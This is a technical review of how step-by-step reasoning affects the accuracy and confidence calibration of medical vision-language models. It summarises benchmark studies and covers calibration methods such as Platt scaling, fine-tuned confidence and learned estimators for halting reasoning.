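In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked seven vision-language models the same medical image questions with two prompts, one requesting a single word or phrase and the other requesting step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Reasoning lowered every model's average accuracy over five benchmarks, by amounts ranging from 1.4 percentage points for Grok-4-Fast to 14.3 for the medical model Hulu-Med-7B. Gemini-3-Flash dropped from 72.1% to 67.0%. Accuracy fell in 34 of the 35 model-benchmark pairs and rose by less than 0.1 points in the other. Step-by-step reasoning made Qwen3-VL more accurate on five general benchmarks, so the problem seems to lie in the medical images rather than the prompt.

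*M3CoTBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,079 medical images from 24 types of examination, with one question per image. Reasoning lowered accuracy for 15 of the models, by as much as 7.9 percentage points for the medical model Lingshu-7B. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each lost less than half a point, or about five questions at most, which could be chance. GPT-5 also often skipped the reasoning steps it was prompted to write, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

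Three models improved. GPT-4.1 gained 1.3 points, and two versions of Qwen3-VL trained to reason gained 4.5 and 3.5 points. But the two Qwen models write out their reasoning under either prompt, so their gains do not compare reasoning with none. A more useful comparison is with the ordinary Qwen3-VL of the same size answering directly. The smaller reasoning model scored 52.8%, against 51.3% for the ordinary one, and the larger scored 55.5%, against 54.6%. These gains are small for the extra computing. The ordinary 8-billion-parameter model took 94 times as long to reason step by step as to answer directly.

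### How a finding gets lost in words

Wu and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy in three stages, illustrated here with the chest film. First, an image encoder turns the film into numbers that the language model can process. Second, the model describes the film in words, a step it would skip if it answered directly, and calls a faint line of uncertain origin "a visible pleural line". Radiologists use that term for the edge of the lung, so the description rules out a skin fold. Third, the model reasons from both the image and its own text, and the text makes up a growing share of its input. A pleural line away from the chest wall does indicate a pneumothorax, so the model reasons correctly from a wrong description.

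Jiang and colleagues found errors of this kind when they read the chains of thought. In a question about a blood cell, the model described the shape of the nucleus but left out the granules around it, which were the defining feature. In later steps, the model built a coherent argument on this incomplete description.

The image may also lose influence as the text grows. *Think More or Look Again?* (Khoramfar, Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of Qwen3.5-9B's attention that went to the images as the model tried to tell two kinds of brain tumour apart. Attention is the weight the network gives to each earlier token. With the built-in reasoning mode on, the images' share dropped below 10% early in the chain of reasoning and hardly recovered when the researchers added a new set of scans. However, attention weights are only a rough guide to what determines an answer.

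To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues blurred the images by increasing amounts. Accuracy fell faster with a chain of thought than with direct answers. It also fell further when they removed the image or replaced it with a black one. Direct answers stayed fairly accurate without any image, so the models were partly guessing from the wording of the question. Some of the advantage of direct answers may therefore come from good guesses and not from a better reading of the image.

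The researchers then gave the models two kinds of help on SLAKE, a set of radiology questions: a box marking the relevant region and a written description of the image from an expert-level model. The table shows accuracy without help and with both.

| Model | Direct, no help | Reasoning, no help | Direct, both | Reasoning, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.91% | 66.16% | 84.35% | 84.45% |
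| InternVL3-8B | 73.99% | 68.71% | 85.11% | 85.29% |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.00% | 75.77% | 85.57% | 85.77% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.37% | 63.24% | 88.50% | 77.85% |

The help improved reasoning more than it improved direct answering, as the explanation predicts, and wrong boxes and descriptions made reasoning less accurate. For the first three models, reasoning ended up ahead by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, which is a tie, although Wu and colleagues describe it as a reversal. Hulu-Med still did much better without reasoning. The descriptions may also have contained some of the answers, so that the models only had to read them. The experiment therefore supports the claim that poor perception holds reasoning back, but it doesn't show that reasoning is an advantage once perception is good.

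### When more reasoning helps

Reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one in models that read only text, so poor perception can't be the whole explanation. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) describes a model that correctly chose colchicine for acute gout when it answered directly. With a chain of thought, it identified colchicine as the acute treatment but then answered incorrectly because it considered side effects that the question had not asked about.

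Khoramfar and colleagues deliberately produced a similar effect using scans from 90 patients, half with glioblastoma (a tumour that starts in the brain) and half with a tumour that had spread from elsewhere. Just before the model committed to an answer, they inserted the word "Wait" to make it continue reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B received both types of scan from the start, contrast-enhanced scans first, its accuracy fell from 64% to 43%, which is below chance. It changed 65 of its 90 answers, 42 of them from right to wrong.

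Giving the model new images at the same point worked better. Qwen was 76% accurate when it read one type of scan first and then received the contrast-enhanced scans before answering, compared with 59% when it had both from the start in the same order. InternVL3.5-8B improved from 54% to 66%. With the scan order reversed, Qwen did not improve, and neither did InternVL on prostate scans. A hospital would have to test which order works for its own model and task.

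Longer reasoning helps some models on some questions. Turning on the built-in reasoning mode raised InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy from 54% to 66% when the model had both types of brain scan from the start, but left Qwen3.5-9B's at 59% while using 20 times as many tokens. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) reports that accuracy generally rose with reasoning length on questions that combine several images, mainly for models that already extracted the visual evidence reliably. But on the 50 cases of *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), GPT-5 scored 25% at low reasoning effort and 26% at high effort, while its average response time rose from 10 to 66 seconds.

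The effect of longer reasoning also depends on the type of question. *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger token budgets helped medical text models trained to reason, especially on hard questions, but gave medical image models little benefit. On general benchmarks, *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports gains on tasks that need reasoning, but no gain or some harm on tasks that mostly need perception. *When to Think and When to Look* (Bi, Bellos and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning helped on average across a set of university-level image questions, and that it helped a small model with clinical diagnosis. In subjects that depend on recognition, short answers were often as good or better.

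Low confidence on its own is therefore a poor reason to reason for longer, especially when the doubt is about what the image shows.

### Why confidence can rise without new evidence

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied how a chain of thought changes confidence scores. They explain its effect on answer-token probability by what they call implicit answer conditioning. Suppose the model is asked for an immediate answer about the chest film and gives "collapsed lung" a probability of 0.60. If it reasons first, it may write that the line runs parallel to the chest wall and must be the edge of a collapsed lung. After that sentence, almost any sensible continuation gives the same answer, so the probability rises to 0.99. The film is the same and the model has not ruled out a skin fold, so the higher number mostly measures how well the answer fits the text before it.

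To follow this process, the researchers took the answer that the model eventually gave and calculated its probability at each point in the chain of thought:

confidence shift at token t = p(final answer | image, question, reasoning up to t) − p(final answer | image, question)

They did this for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images. Some rise in the probability is expected even from a perfect reasoner, because it is calculated for whichever answer the chain ended on. But it rose at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong, so the rise did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

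### What happened to the scores

Welch and colleagues used four benchmarks, none of them medical: MathVista; OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge; MMMU-Pro-Vision, which has expert-level questions; and Oxford-IIIT Pet, where the task is to identify the breed of a cat or dog. They tested four ordinary models with and without a prompt to reason, and one model trained to reason.

Their main measure was the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). It starts from the error rate that remains as the system rejects more and more of its least confident answers:

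PRR = improvement over random rejection / improvement that a perfect ranking would give

A PRR of 1 means the score ranks every right answer above every wrong one, and 0 means it ranks them no better than chance. PRR compares the score with the best possible ranking of the same answers, so it depends little on the model's accuracy.

The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The three figures in each cell are for the ordinary model without reasoning, the same model prompted to reason, and the version trained to reason. Sampling agreement used ten runs.

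| Benchmark | Accuracy | PRR, answer-token probability | PRR, sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 79%, 76%, 77% | 0.71, 0.23, 0.12 | 0.53, 0.26, 0.22 |
| OK-VQA | 56%, 52%, 56% | 0.53, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.44, 0.48, 0.50 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 38%, 46%, 57% | 0.45, 0.12, 0.36 | 0.11, 0.43, 0.46 |
| MathVista | 64%, 70%, 80% | 0.43, 0.22, 0.01 | 0.35, 0.68, 0.77 |

On MathVista, the model trained to reason was by far the most accurate, but its answer-token probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Prompting the four ordinary models to reason lowered the PRR of answer-token probability for each of them on all four benchmarks.

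A measure that combines accuracy with ranking can hide a decline in ranking. Welch and colleagues also report the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC), which is the share of cases that the model both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. With prompted reasoning on MathVista, the model made fewer mistakes and the AUGRC for answer-token probability improved from 0.143 to 0.126, even though the PRR halved because the score had become worse at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

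### The masking tests

If stating the answer in the chain of thought raises its probability, hiding the answer should make the score informative again. Welch and colleagues tested this on 3,900 OK-VQA questions where the chain of thought contained the final answer. They masked every exact mention of the answer and recalculated its probability. Accuracy stayed the same because the answers did not change. The PRR rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the model's 0.50 without reasoning. Masking an equal number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

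This is good evidence that mentions of the answer cause much of the problem on OK-VQA. The evidence from MathVista is weaker. Masking the answer raised the PRR from 0.12 to 0.20, still far below the 0.52 without reasoning, while random masking lowered it to about −0.03. The gain from masking the answer may be small because a calculation can determine the answer without stating it. For example, a chain of thought that ends in "12 minus 4" makes 8 very likely even if 8 never appears.

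Length alone does not explain the rise in confidence. Longer reasoning chains had lower confidence on average, probably because harder questions take more reasoning. Confidence was higher when the chain mentioned the final answer more often, even when that answer was wrong.

The effect became extreme when the researchers had Qwen3-VL-8B reason and answer several times on each of 200 MathVista questions, with all its earlier text still in context. After a single round, the model gave its answer a probability close to 1, although its accuracy was not improving. A system that made an uncertain model keep reasoning until it was confident would therefore stop almost immediately, whether or not the answer was right.

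### Why sampling agreement holds up better

Sampling agreement avoids part of this problem because each run generates a separate chain of thought. On the chest film, seven of ten runs might answer collapsed lung and three might answer skin fold. The agreement would then be 0.7, even if every run gave its own answer a probability of 0.99.

Prompted reasoning raised the PRR of sampling agreement for all four ordinary models on OK-VQA, MMMU-Pro-Vision and MathVista. It also lowered the expected calibration error of agreement in all 16 model-benchmark pairs, but the error remained large, at 10 to 54 percentage points.

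The exception was Oxford-IIIT Pet, where reasoning lowered the PRR of agreement for all four models. This matters for medicine because recognizing a finding on a scan is more like naming a breed from a photograph than solving a math problem. Runs that all miss the same detail can agree on a wrong answer. Once the models reasoned, agreement was still a better score than answer-token probability on this benchmark, but neither was strong.

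Results from medical images are encouraging, but they do not compare the same model with and without reasoning. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models that reinforcement learning had trained to give correct answers. On SLAKE, agreement among eight runs had an AUROC of 0.83 for Qwen3-VL-2B and 0.74 for MedGemma1.5-4B, while the models' stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.51, close to chance.

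The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes a model's stated confidence more reliable. Welch and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B whether its answer was right and used the probability of "yes" as the confidence score. With reasoning, the PRR of this score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 on MathVista but fell from 0.71 to 0.31 on Oxford-IIIT Pet. They also cite work by Yoon and colleagues in which reasoning improved the calibration of stated confidence in text models. Two other studies of text models found that more reasoning made calibration worse. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), going from low to high reasoning effort raised the calibration error by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude on questions that models got wrong at every effort level. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models how confident experts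 were in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident, and letting them search for evidence helped far more than reasoning did.

### What this means for halting

A simple halting rule ends the reasoning when answer-token probability passes a threshold such as 0.98. If medical models behave like those Welch and colleagues tested, this rule will tend to stop soon after the model has written its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is right. On the chest film, it could stop before the model checks for lung markings beyond the line, the step that might have exposed the mistake. If the system also uses the same probability to decide whether to defer, it will then accept the wrong answer.

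High answer-token probability may be a reasonable sign that the model has finished reasoning. Stopping there can save computation, provided the system uses a different score to decide whether to answer or defer. An engineer can check whether the probability also tracks correctness by recording it at several points in each reasoning chain on labelled medical cases. If it rises as much for wrong answers as for right ones, it is a poor guide to whether an answer is good enough.

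Shorter reasoning and repeated sampling can both limit the harm from long reasoning. Oh and colleagues recommend concise reasoning with several parallel runs for easier medical questions, and longer reasoning only for complex ones. But even a short chain can commit the model to an answer. On OK-VQA, Qwen3-VL-8B's chains of thought averaged only 49 tokens, yet the PRR of its answer-token probability fell by more than half.

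For a question that depends on recognition, it is often better to have the model answer directly, without a chain of thought. In 13 of the 16 pairings that Welch and colleagues tested, the answer-token probability of a direct answer had a higher PRR than agreement among ten reasoned answers, and it needs only one short run. This advantage is useful only where direct answers are accurate enough to use. They were not on MathVista, where reasoning made most models more accurate.

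Sampling uses many tokens when a question needs reasoning. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason wrote about 1,400 tokens per MathVista question, so ten runs take about 14,000. Fewer runs use fewer tokens but give a weaker score. In tests by Xie and colleagues, cutting the number of runs from eight to two lowered the AUROC for Qwen3-VL-2B on SLAKE from 0.83 to 0.74.

Using agreement among samples to decide when to stop reasoning takes even more compute, because the system has to sample during the reasoning as well as at the end. Checking at five points with ten continuations each would take 50 continuations for one case. Sampling only at the end takes less compute, but then the system needs another signal for when to stop.

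## Correcting overconfident scores

If a medical VLM gives a score of 0.98 to answers that are right 80% of the time, the system can convert 0.98 to 0.80 before comparing it with a threshold. An engineer fits the conversion to labelled cases without changing the model. Training the model, or a component that reads its internal state, takes more work but can also make the score better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

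### Temperature and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling divides a model's logits, the raw numbers it converts into probabilities, by one constant, T, which the engineer chooses to fit a calibration set. For a yes-or-no question, T = 2 replaces the odds with their square root. A probability of 0.98, for example, means odds of 49 to 1, which become 7 to 1, or a probability of 0.875. No value of T can bring the more likely of two answers below 0.5, so the method cannot fully correct a model that does worse than chance.

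Platt scaling has two constants and works on any confidence score c, including a stated percentage:

corrected confidence = σ(a × c + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Among the ten answers about chest films from the start of the report, five of the six with a score of 0.9 were right, as were two of the four with a score of 0.6. Fitting the curve to them gives a = 5.37 and b = −3.22, which turn 0.9 into 0.83 and 0.6 into 0.50. The ECE on these answers drops from 8 percentage points to zero, although a real test would need new cases.

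The correction can change which answers the system defers. If an error counts as much as ten reviews, Chow's threshold is 0.90. With the raw scores, the system accepts the six answers scored 0.9, and one of them is wrong, which counts as much as ten reviews. With the corrected scores, it defers all six, which requires six reviews.

### Why the ranking stays the same

A correction g is strictly increasing if a higher raw score always gives a higher corrected score. AUROC depends only on which answer scores higher in each pair of one right and one wrong answer, so a strictly increasing correction leaves it at 0.69 for the ten chest-film answers.

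An increasing correction g also leaves the available combinations of coverage and selective error unchanged, because the cases with c ≥ t are the same as those with g(c) ≥ g(t). With the ten answers, a threshold can accept none, the top six with one error, or all ten with three errors. No increasing correction adds a fourth choice, because it gives the wrong answer at 0.9 the same corrected score as the five right ones. It also cannot restore the ranking that answer-token probability loses when a chain of thought has already stated the answer.

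Platt scaling preserves the order of scores whenever a is positive. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function, which can merge neighbouring scores into ties and so change the AUROC slightly. Temperature scaling can reorder cases when a question has more than two options. For example, suppose the top answer in one case has a probability of 0.60, with the rest split evenly over three other options, and the top answer in another case has 0.58, with the rest on a single alternative. With T = 2, these probabilities become 0.41 and 0.54, so the order of the two cases reverses. The engineer chooses T to improve calibration, so there is no reason to expect this reordering to improve the ranking.

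### What the corrections achieved on medical images

Byun tested eight models on 2,012 questions about radiology images, 670 of them yes-or-no and the rest open-ended. The confidence score was the agreement among 20 runs. The smallest Qwen3-VL model was 56% accurate with an average confidence of 86%. The largest was 65% accurate with an average confidence of 95%, so the gap stayed at 30 points. Across all three model families, moving to a larger model improved calibration in eight comparisons and worsened it in seven. Neither warning the model that it would be punished for confident mistakes nor asking it to reason first reliably helped.

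Platt scaling worked much better. For the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it cut the average ECE of stated confidence from 24 to 4 points on yes-or-no questions and from 42 to 4 on open ones. A prompt asking for three guesses with probabilities reduced the error on open questions only to 36 points. The corrected scores may be less accurate than an ECE of 4 points suggests, because about 10 points of error remained when Byun put equal numbers of answers in each confidence group. Some of that error could be due to chance in small groups.

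As the proof requires, Platt scaling left the AUROC unchanged, at 0.71 for Qwen3-VL-8B's stated confidence on open questions. To improve the ranking, Byun added a second signal meant to detect visual hallucination, where an answer does not come from what the image shows. The system samples ten answers from the original image and ten from a slightly altered copy, groups them by meaning and contrasts the two sets to get a hallucination score h. It then fits:

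corrected confidence = σ(a × c + b × h + d)

With invented constants a = 4, b = −3 and d = −1, an answer with c = 0.95 and h = 0.9 gets a corrected confidence of 0.52. An answer with c = 0.80 and h = 0.1 gets 0.87 and so ranks higher. The corrected confidence still increases with c, but the correction can now reorder cases because it also depends on h.

This hallucination-aware calibration raised AUROC by an average of 0.053 over the eight models, and by 0.073 on open questions, and it calibrated scores about as well as Platt scaling. On yes-or-no questions the results were mixed, and the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits was a more useful second signal. The method needs 20 extra runs, so it should be compared with other scores that use repeated runs. For InternVL3-8B on open questions, adding the hallucination score to stated confidence raised AUROC from 0.61 to 0.74, but agreement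 among 20 runs alone gave 0.76. Adding the hallucination score to agreement raised AUROC to 0.79. Fitting the constants took only 100 to 200 labelled examples, far fewer than a hospital needs to verify a low error rate.

### Why a squared-error reward favours honesty

Training can change the score itself, but the training objective has to make an honest number the best one to report. Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let the penalty be (c − z)². For an answer that is right 70% of the time:

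average penalty = 0.7 × (1 − c)² + 0.3 × c² = (c − 0.7)² + 0.21

The average penalty is lowest at c = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. Reporting 0.9 raises it to 0.25, and reporting 1 raises it to 0.30. For any chance p of being right, the average penalty is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), so the model always does best by reporting c = p. This result depends on squaring the distance between c and z. Without the square, the average penalty at p = 0.7 would be 0.7 − 0.4c, and the model would do best by reporting 1.

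A model that cannot distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones minimises the penalty by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence every time, so the proof does not guarantee that the scores will rank answers usefully.

### Fine-tuning on altered images and options

Senoglu and colleagues used a squared-error penalty to fine-tune MedGemma-4B on 4,000 multiple-choice questions from OmniMedVQA, a large set of questions about medical images. They made four versions of each question: the original, one with a black image, one with new wrong options in a new order, and one with both changes. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of correct answers became the target for its confidence.

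A second term in the training objective compares the model's confidence across the versions. If the model is right seven times in ten with the film and three times in ten with a black image, its confidence should drop by 0.4 when the black image replaces the film. A third term pulls confidence towards 0.5, because the researchers found that squared error alone tended to drive the scores to extremes. A fourth discourages changes to the model's answers.

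The pull towards 0.5 weakens the guarantee that the model scores best by reporting its actual chance of being right. In the MedGemma version, squared error had a weight of 0.2 and the pull had a weight of 0.8. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, the two terms together favour a confidence of 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.54. The comparison between versions offsets some of this, but the trained model was still underconfident on OmniMedVQA, where its average confidence works out at about 64%, against an accuracy of 80.5%.

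On 3,000 test questions from OmniMedVQA, the new method raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.63 to 0.93 but worsened the ECE from 15 to 18 points. ConfTuner, an earlier fine-tuning method that also uses squared error, had an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 7 points. On PMC-VQA, which was not used in training, the new method cut the ECE from 45 to 10 points but raised the AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.64. On the hardest set, MedXpertQA, the ECE fell from 66 to 18 points, but the AUROC stayed near chance, at 0.51.

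Accuracy changed by less than one point on the two new collections and rose by ten points on OmniMedVQA. Without the term that protects the answers, accuracy on PMC-VQA would have dropped by 15 points. The baselines did not include Platt scaling, which might have achieved much of the improvement in ECE with far less work. Better ranking is the main reason to train, but most of that improvement disappeared on new questions.

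### Confidence for a report and for each sentence

A radiology report makes many claims, and some may be right while others are wrong. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) trained MedGemma-4B to add confidence scores to its reports on chest X-rays from the public collection MIMIC-CXR. Their method, ConRad, has two versions. One gives a single score for the whole report and was trained on 3,000 examples, and the other gives a score after each sentence and was trained on 1,500.

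ConRad uses a logarithmic reward, s × ln(c) + (1 − s) × ln(1 − c), where s measures correctness and c is the model's stated confidence. This reward is also highest on average when c matches the expected value of s, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A wrong sentence with a confidence of 0.99 has a penalty of 4.6, whereas a squared-error penalty never exceeds 1. For whole reports, s is the GREEN score, which a language model assigns from 0 to 1 by comparing the report with the radiologist's. A confidence of 0.3 therefore means a predicted GREEN score of 0.3, not a 30% chance that the report is right.

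The baseline was the same model prompted to state its confidence. On whole reports, ConRad cut the ECE from 64 to 11 points and raised the correlation between confidence and GREEN from 0.14 to 0.43. A small network trained on the model's internal state did nearly as well, with an ECE of 12 points and a correlation of 0.37. On single sentences, ConRad cut the ECE from 44 to 24 points and raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.63.

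The training updated the model only on the confidence numbers, and report quality hardly changed. The average GREEN score was 0.252, compared with 0.257 for the baseline. But the original model scored 0.283 when it wrote a report without stating its confidence, so asking for the number lowered report quality more than the training did.

The sentence scores are too weak for a radiologist to rely on when choosing which sentences to accept unread. The radiologist's report supported 42% of all sentences, and 56% of those with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Only 53 of the 6,317 sentences had a confidence of 10, and 36% of those were unsupported. A radiologist could still use the scores to decide which sentences to check first.

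### Reading confidence from a frozen model

Reinforcement learning can make a model more accurate but its stated confidence less reliable. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B on 4,919 SLAKE questions about 450 images, rewarding correct answers. After one training run, the model stated 100% confidence on all but one of 1,061 test questions, although its accuracy was about 64%.

One remedy is to reward correctness and accurate confidence together. RLCR does this with the reward z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the model's stated confidence. If c equals p, the probability that the answer is correct, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model should still choose the answer most likely to be right. The proof identifies the best policy but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. In practice, the model trained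 with RLCR gave only two confidence values, 0 and 1, and its accuracy on SLAKE was 61%.

Xie and colleagues instead froze the model after training it to answer, so its answers and accuracy stay the same, and built a separate confidence estimator, DualRead. DualRead runs the question and finished answer through the model again and records its internal state. One small network uses the state just before the answer to estimate whether the model can handle the question. Another part makes a second estimate from the state after the answer and the image regions whose internal representations most resemble the answer's. DualRead applies temperature scaling to each estimate and averages their log-odds, so estimates of 0.9 and 0.5 combine to 0.75.

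The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-2B on SLAKE and averages over six other collections, with 4,584 questions in all. SAPLMA is a simpler estimator that uses one internal state from a middle layer of the same frozen model.

| Score | Accuracy, SLAKE | AUROC, SLAKE | ECE, SLAKE | AUROC, new collections | ECE, new collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 64% | 0.54 | 36% | 0.51 | 47% |
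| RLCR | 61% | 0.82 | 15% | 0.61 | 36% |
| SAPLMA | 64% | 0.94 | 4% | 0.70 | 21% |
| DualRead | 64% | 0.95 | 3% | 0.67 | 22% |

On SLAKE, DualRead ranked answers very well, but SAPLMA did almost as well there and slightly better on the new collections. The pattern was the same for MedGemma1.5-4B. The temperature fitted on SLAKE did not calibrate either estimator on the new collections, where both had an ECE above 20 points. A hospital would therefore need its own labelled cases to fit the temperature.

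Before reinforcement learning, Qwen's own confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70 on the new collections. The comparison is only approximate, because this figure was calculated from the probabilities of the confidence tokens rather than the printed number, and the model's answers were different. Still, it suggests that on unfamiliar questions the estimators mostly recovered information already present in the original model's confidence.

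DualRead seems to use the image. Xie and colleagues replaced SLAKE images with real images that changed the correct answer, and looked at cases where the model answered correctly with the original image but incorrectly with the replacement. DualRead's confidence was lower for the replacement in 78% of these cases, counting ties as half, compared with 52% for stated confidence.

### Scoring the options directly

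*OmniMed-Jev* describes a model that assigns a probability to each option in a given list instead of writing an answer. The options can be diagnoses, "yes" and "no" for a single finding, or the values on a scale. The model reads the image, the question and the list, which has a marker after each option. A small added network scores the model's internal state at each marker to produce the probabilities. Training raises the probability of the correct option.

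The baseline used the same MedGemma model and the same 23,558 training cases, but learned to write its answers as text. The researchers got probabilities from it by calculating how likely it was to write each option and rescaling the results to add up to one. Each pair in the table gives the text baseline first and OmniMed-Jev second. Lower ECE and AURC are better.

| Task | Top option right | ECE | AURC |
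|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying an image | 55%, 64% | 26%, 8% | 0.20, 0.14 |
| Detecting chest X-ray findings | 52%, 94% | 30%, 1% | 0.25, 0.01 |
| Counting blood cells | 0%, 32% | 42%, 4% | 1.00, 0.39 |
| Estimating a measurement | 47%, 48% | 13%, 9% | 0.23, 0.23 |

The reconstructed probabilities make the baseline look worse than it is, so the large calibration gains may be overstated. The baseline's written answers were right on 127 of the 200 classification questions, against 128 for OmniMed-Jev, but the baseline's reconstructed probabilities favoured the right class on only 110. In counting, the baseline wrote the correct number 13% of the time, but its reconstructed probabilities never ranked the correct number first. OmniMed-Jev's counting figures also include 75 easier counts that the baseline's figures leave out.

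The result for chest findings also needs careful interpretation, because most findings are absent from most films and a model can be right very often by answering "no". OmniMed-Jev scored 0.56 on F1, a measure that balances missed findings against false alarms. The text baseline scored 0.54, and reporting no findings would score 0.52.

Accuracy was similar except in cell counting, where OmniMed-Jev was off by 2.5 on average and the baseline by 2.1. The main comparison does not include a baseline corrected by temperature or Platt scaling, so it does not show how much of the gain requires a new kind of model. Scoring options directly is still a sensible design when a hospital can list the possible answers in advance, because it avoids reconstructing probabilities from text.

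### When the result depends on the judge

Calibration and ranking both depend on labels that mark each answer right or wrong. The system can label multiple-choice answers by comparing letters, but for free text a person or program has to decide, for example, whether "air in the pleural space" matches "pneumothorax".

In a small test, one label can change the metrics a lot. If a strict judge rejects that phrase, and it was one of the five right answers with a confidence of 0.9 in the ten-answer example, the ECE rises from 8 to 18 points and the AUROC drops from 0.69 to 0.58, even though the answers and their scores are the same.

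Byun used the small language model Qwen3-4B to judge free-text answers and had a human expert check 125 of its decisions. The expert accepted 62% of the answers, compared with 51% for Qwen3-4B, 69% for a larger Qwen model and 36% for GPT-5. GPT-5 sometimes rejected harmless rewording, such as "no disease" where the reference answer was "none". Byun deliberately included many answers on which the judges disagreed, so their acceptance rates would usually differ less. Even so, an overly strict judge makes a model look more overconfident than it is, and Platt scaling fitted to that judge's labels would push the model's confidence scores too low.

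The judge can also change which confidence score looks best. *Rethinking Correctness for Uncertainty Estimation in Clinical Prediction with Vision–Language Models* (Zhu, Liang and Zhu, 2026) tested this on 23,254 predictions from patient records, some with heart tracings as images. On one intensive-care task, an uncertainty score called LogTokU had a higher AUROC than another score, Self-Certainty, when a language model judged the answers (0.59 versus 0.53), but a lower one when a smaller text-matching model did (0.44 versus 0.51).

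Two reviewers also labelled 450 of the predictions by hand. Exact matching agreed with them best, accepting none of the 221 wrong answers and rejecting four of the 229 right ones. The tasks favoured exact matching more than free text would, because each had a fixed list of labels. The language-model judge accepted all the right answers, but also 16 of the 30 answers the reviewers had marked invalid or uncertain. Such mistakes could particularly distort a test of deferral, because if the judge marks a hedged answer with a high uncertainty score as right, the test counts a useful warning as a false alarm.

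A method trained on a judge's labels learns to predict the judge's ratings, which may differ from what clinicians would accept. Bani-Harouni and colleagues had three raters score every sentence in 50 reports. ConRad's confidence had a correlation of 0.27 with the raters' average scores and 0.43 with GREEN's scores on the full test set, although the two figures use different kinds of correlation. Its AUROC was 0.61 for identifying reports in which most raters accepted every sentence. Fifty reports are too few for a precise estimate, but a hospital could run the same check on its own reports before relying on an automatic judge. The sample should include partial and hedged answers, where judges are most likely to disagree.

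## Halting reasoning with a learned confidence estimator

DualRead and similar networks read a model's internal state after it has answered. Such a network can also run during the chain of thought and end it once its score is high enough. *MedAlign* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for questions about medical images. The paper calls the network a meta-cognitive uncertainty estimator and reports that it shortened reasoning by 51.6% compared with fixed-depth reasoning. However, the formulas do not work as printed, and the most striking accuracy result has a simpler explanation than the one the paper gives.

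MedAlign adapts LLaVA-Med-1.5, an open medical VLM with 7 billion parameters, into several "experts" for different clinical specialties. Preference training teaches the model to favour a correct answer over a plausible wrong one, and to favour an answer more when the image supports it than when the image contradicts it. A retrieval system compares the image and question with a database for each specialty, picks the expert whose database matches best and adds the retrieved text to the prompt. The estimator then controls how long that expert reasons. *Enhancing Medical Large Vision-Language Models via Alignment Distillation* (Chang, 2026) uses the name MedAlign for a different method, which trains a model's attention to images.

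### Scoring one step of reasoning

Suppose that MedAlign receives the chest film and picks a chest expert. Partway through its chain of thought, the expert has described the thin line near the top of the left lung. Its hidden state h is the list of numbers from which it computes the next token. The estimator, a network with one hidden layer, turns h into a base score between 0 and 1:

base = g(h)

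The system then checks how stable the expert's output is by moving h slightly towards the average hidden state μ of another expert, where ε sets the size of the nudge:

h′ = (1 − ε) × h + ε × μ

The system uses the expert whose knowledge helps the chest expert most. To find it, Chen and colleagues measure how each expert's accuracy changes when it receives knowledge from another:

influence of i on j = accuracy of j with knowledge from i − accuracy of j alone

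They average this over several random restarts and keep only influences that are statistically significant and large enough. If knowledge from the cardiology expert raises the chest expert's accuracy from 80% to 84%, and no other specialty raises it more, μ comes from cardiology.

Next, the system compares the expert's output probabilities before the nudge (P) and after it (P′). It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each set of probabilities lies from their average, M:

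JS = ½ Σ P × ln(P/M) + ½ Σ P′ × ln(P′/M)

The divergence is 0 if the nudge changes nothing and reaches its maximum of ln 2, or 0.69, if P and P′ have no outcome in common. The final score subtracts it from the base:

confidence = σ(base − α × JS/s)

Here s scales the divergence, α sets its weight, and σ is the S-shaped function from Platt scaling. Suppose the base score is 0.90 and the nudge lowers the probability of "collapsed lung" from 0.9 to 0.4, with the rest going to "skin fold". The divergence is 0.148. If s is ln 2 and α is 1, the penalty is 0.21 and the confidence is σ(0.69) = 0.67. If the nudge had changed nothing, the confidence would have been σ(0.90) = 0.71.

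The penalty is based on the assumption that a sound conclusion should survive a small disturbance, but a wrong conclusion can be just as stable once it appears in the reasoning chain. The disturbance also moves the model's state towards a related specialty rather than the competing interpretation, so it may not test the doubt about the skin fold at all.

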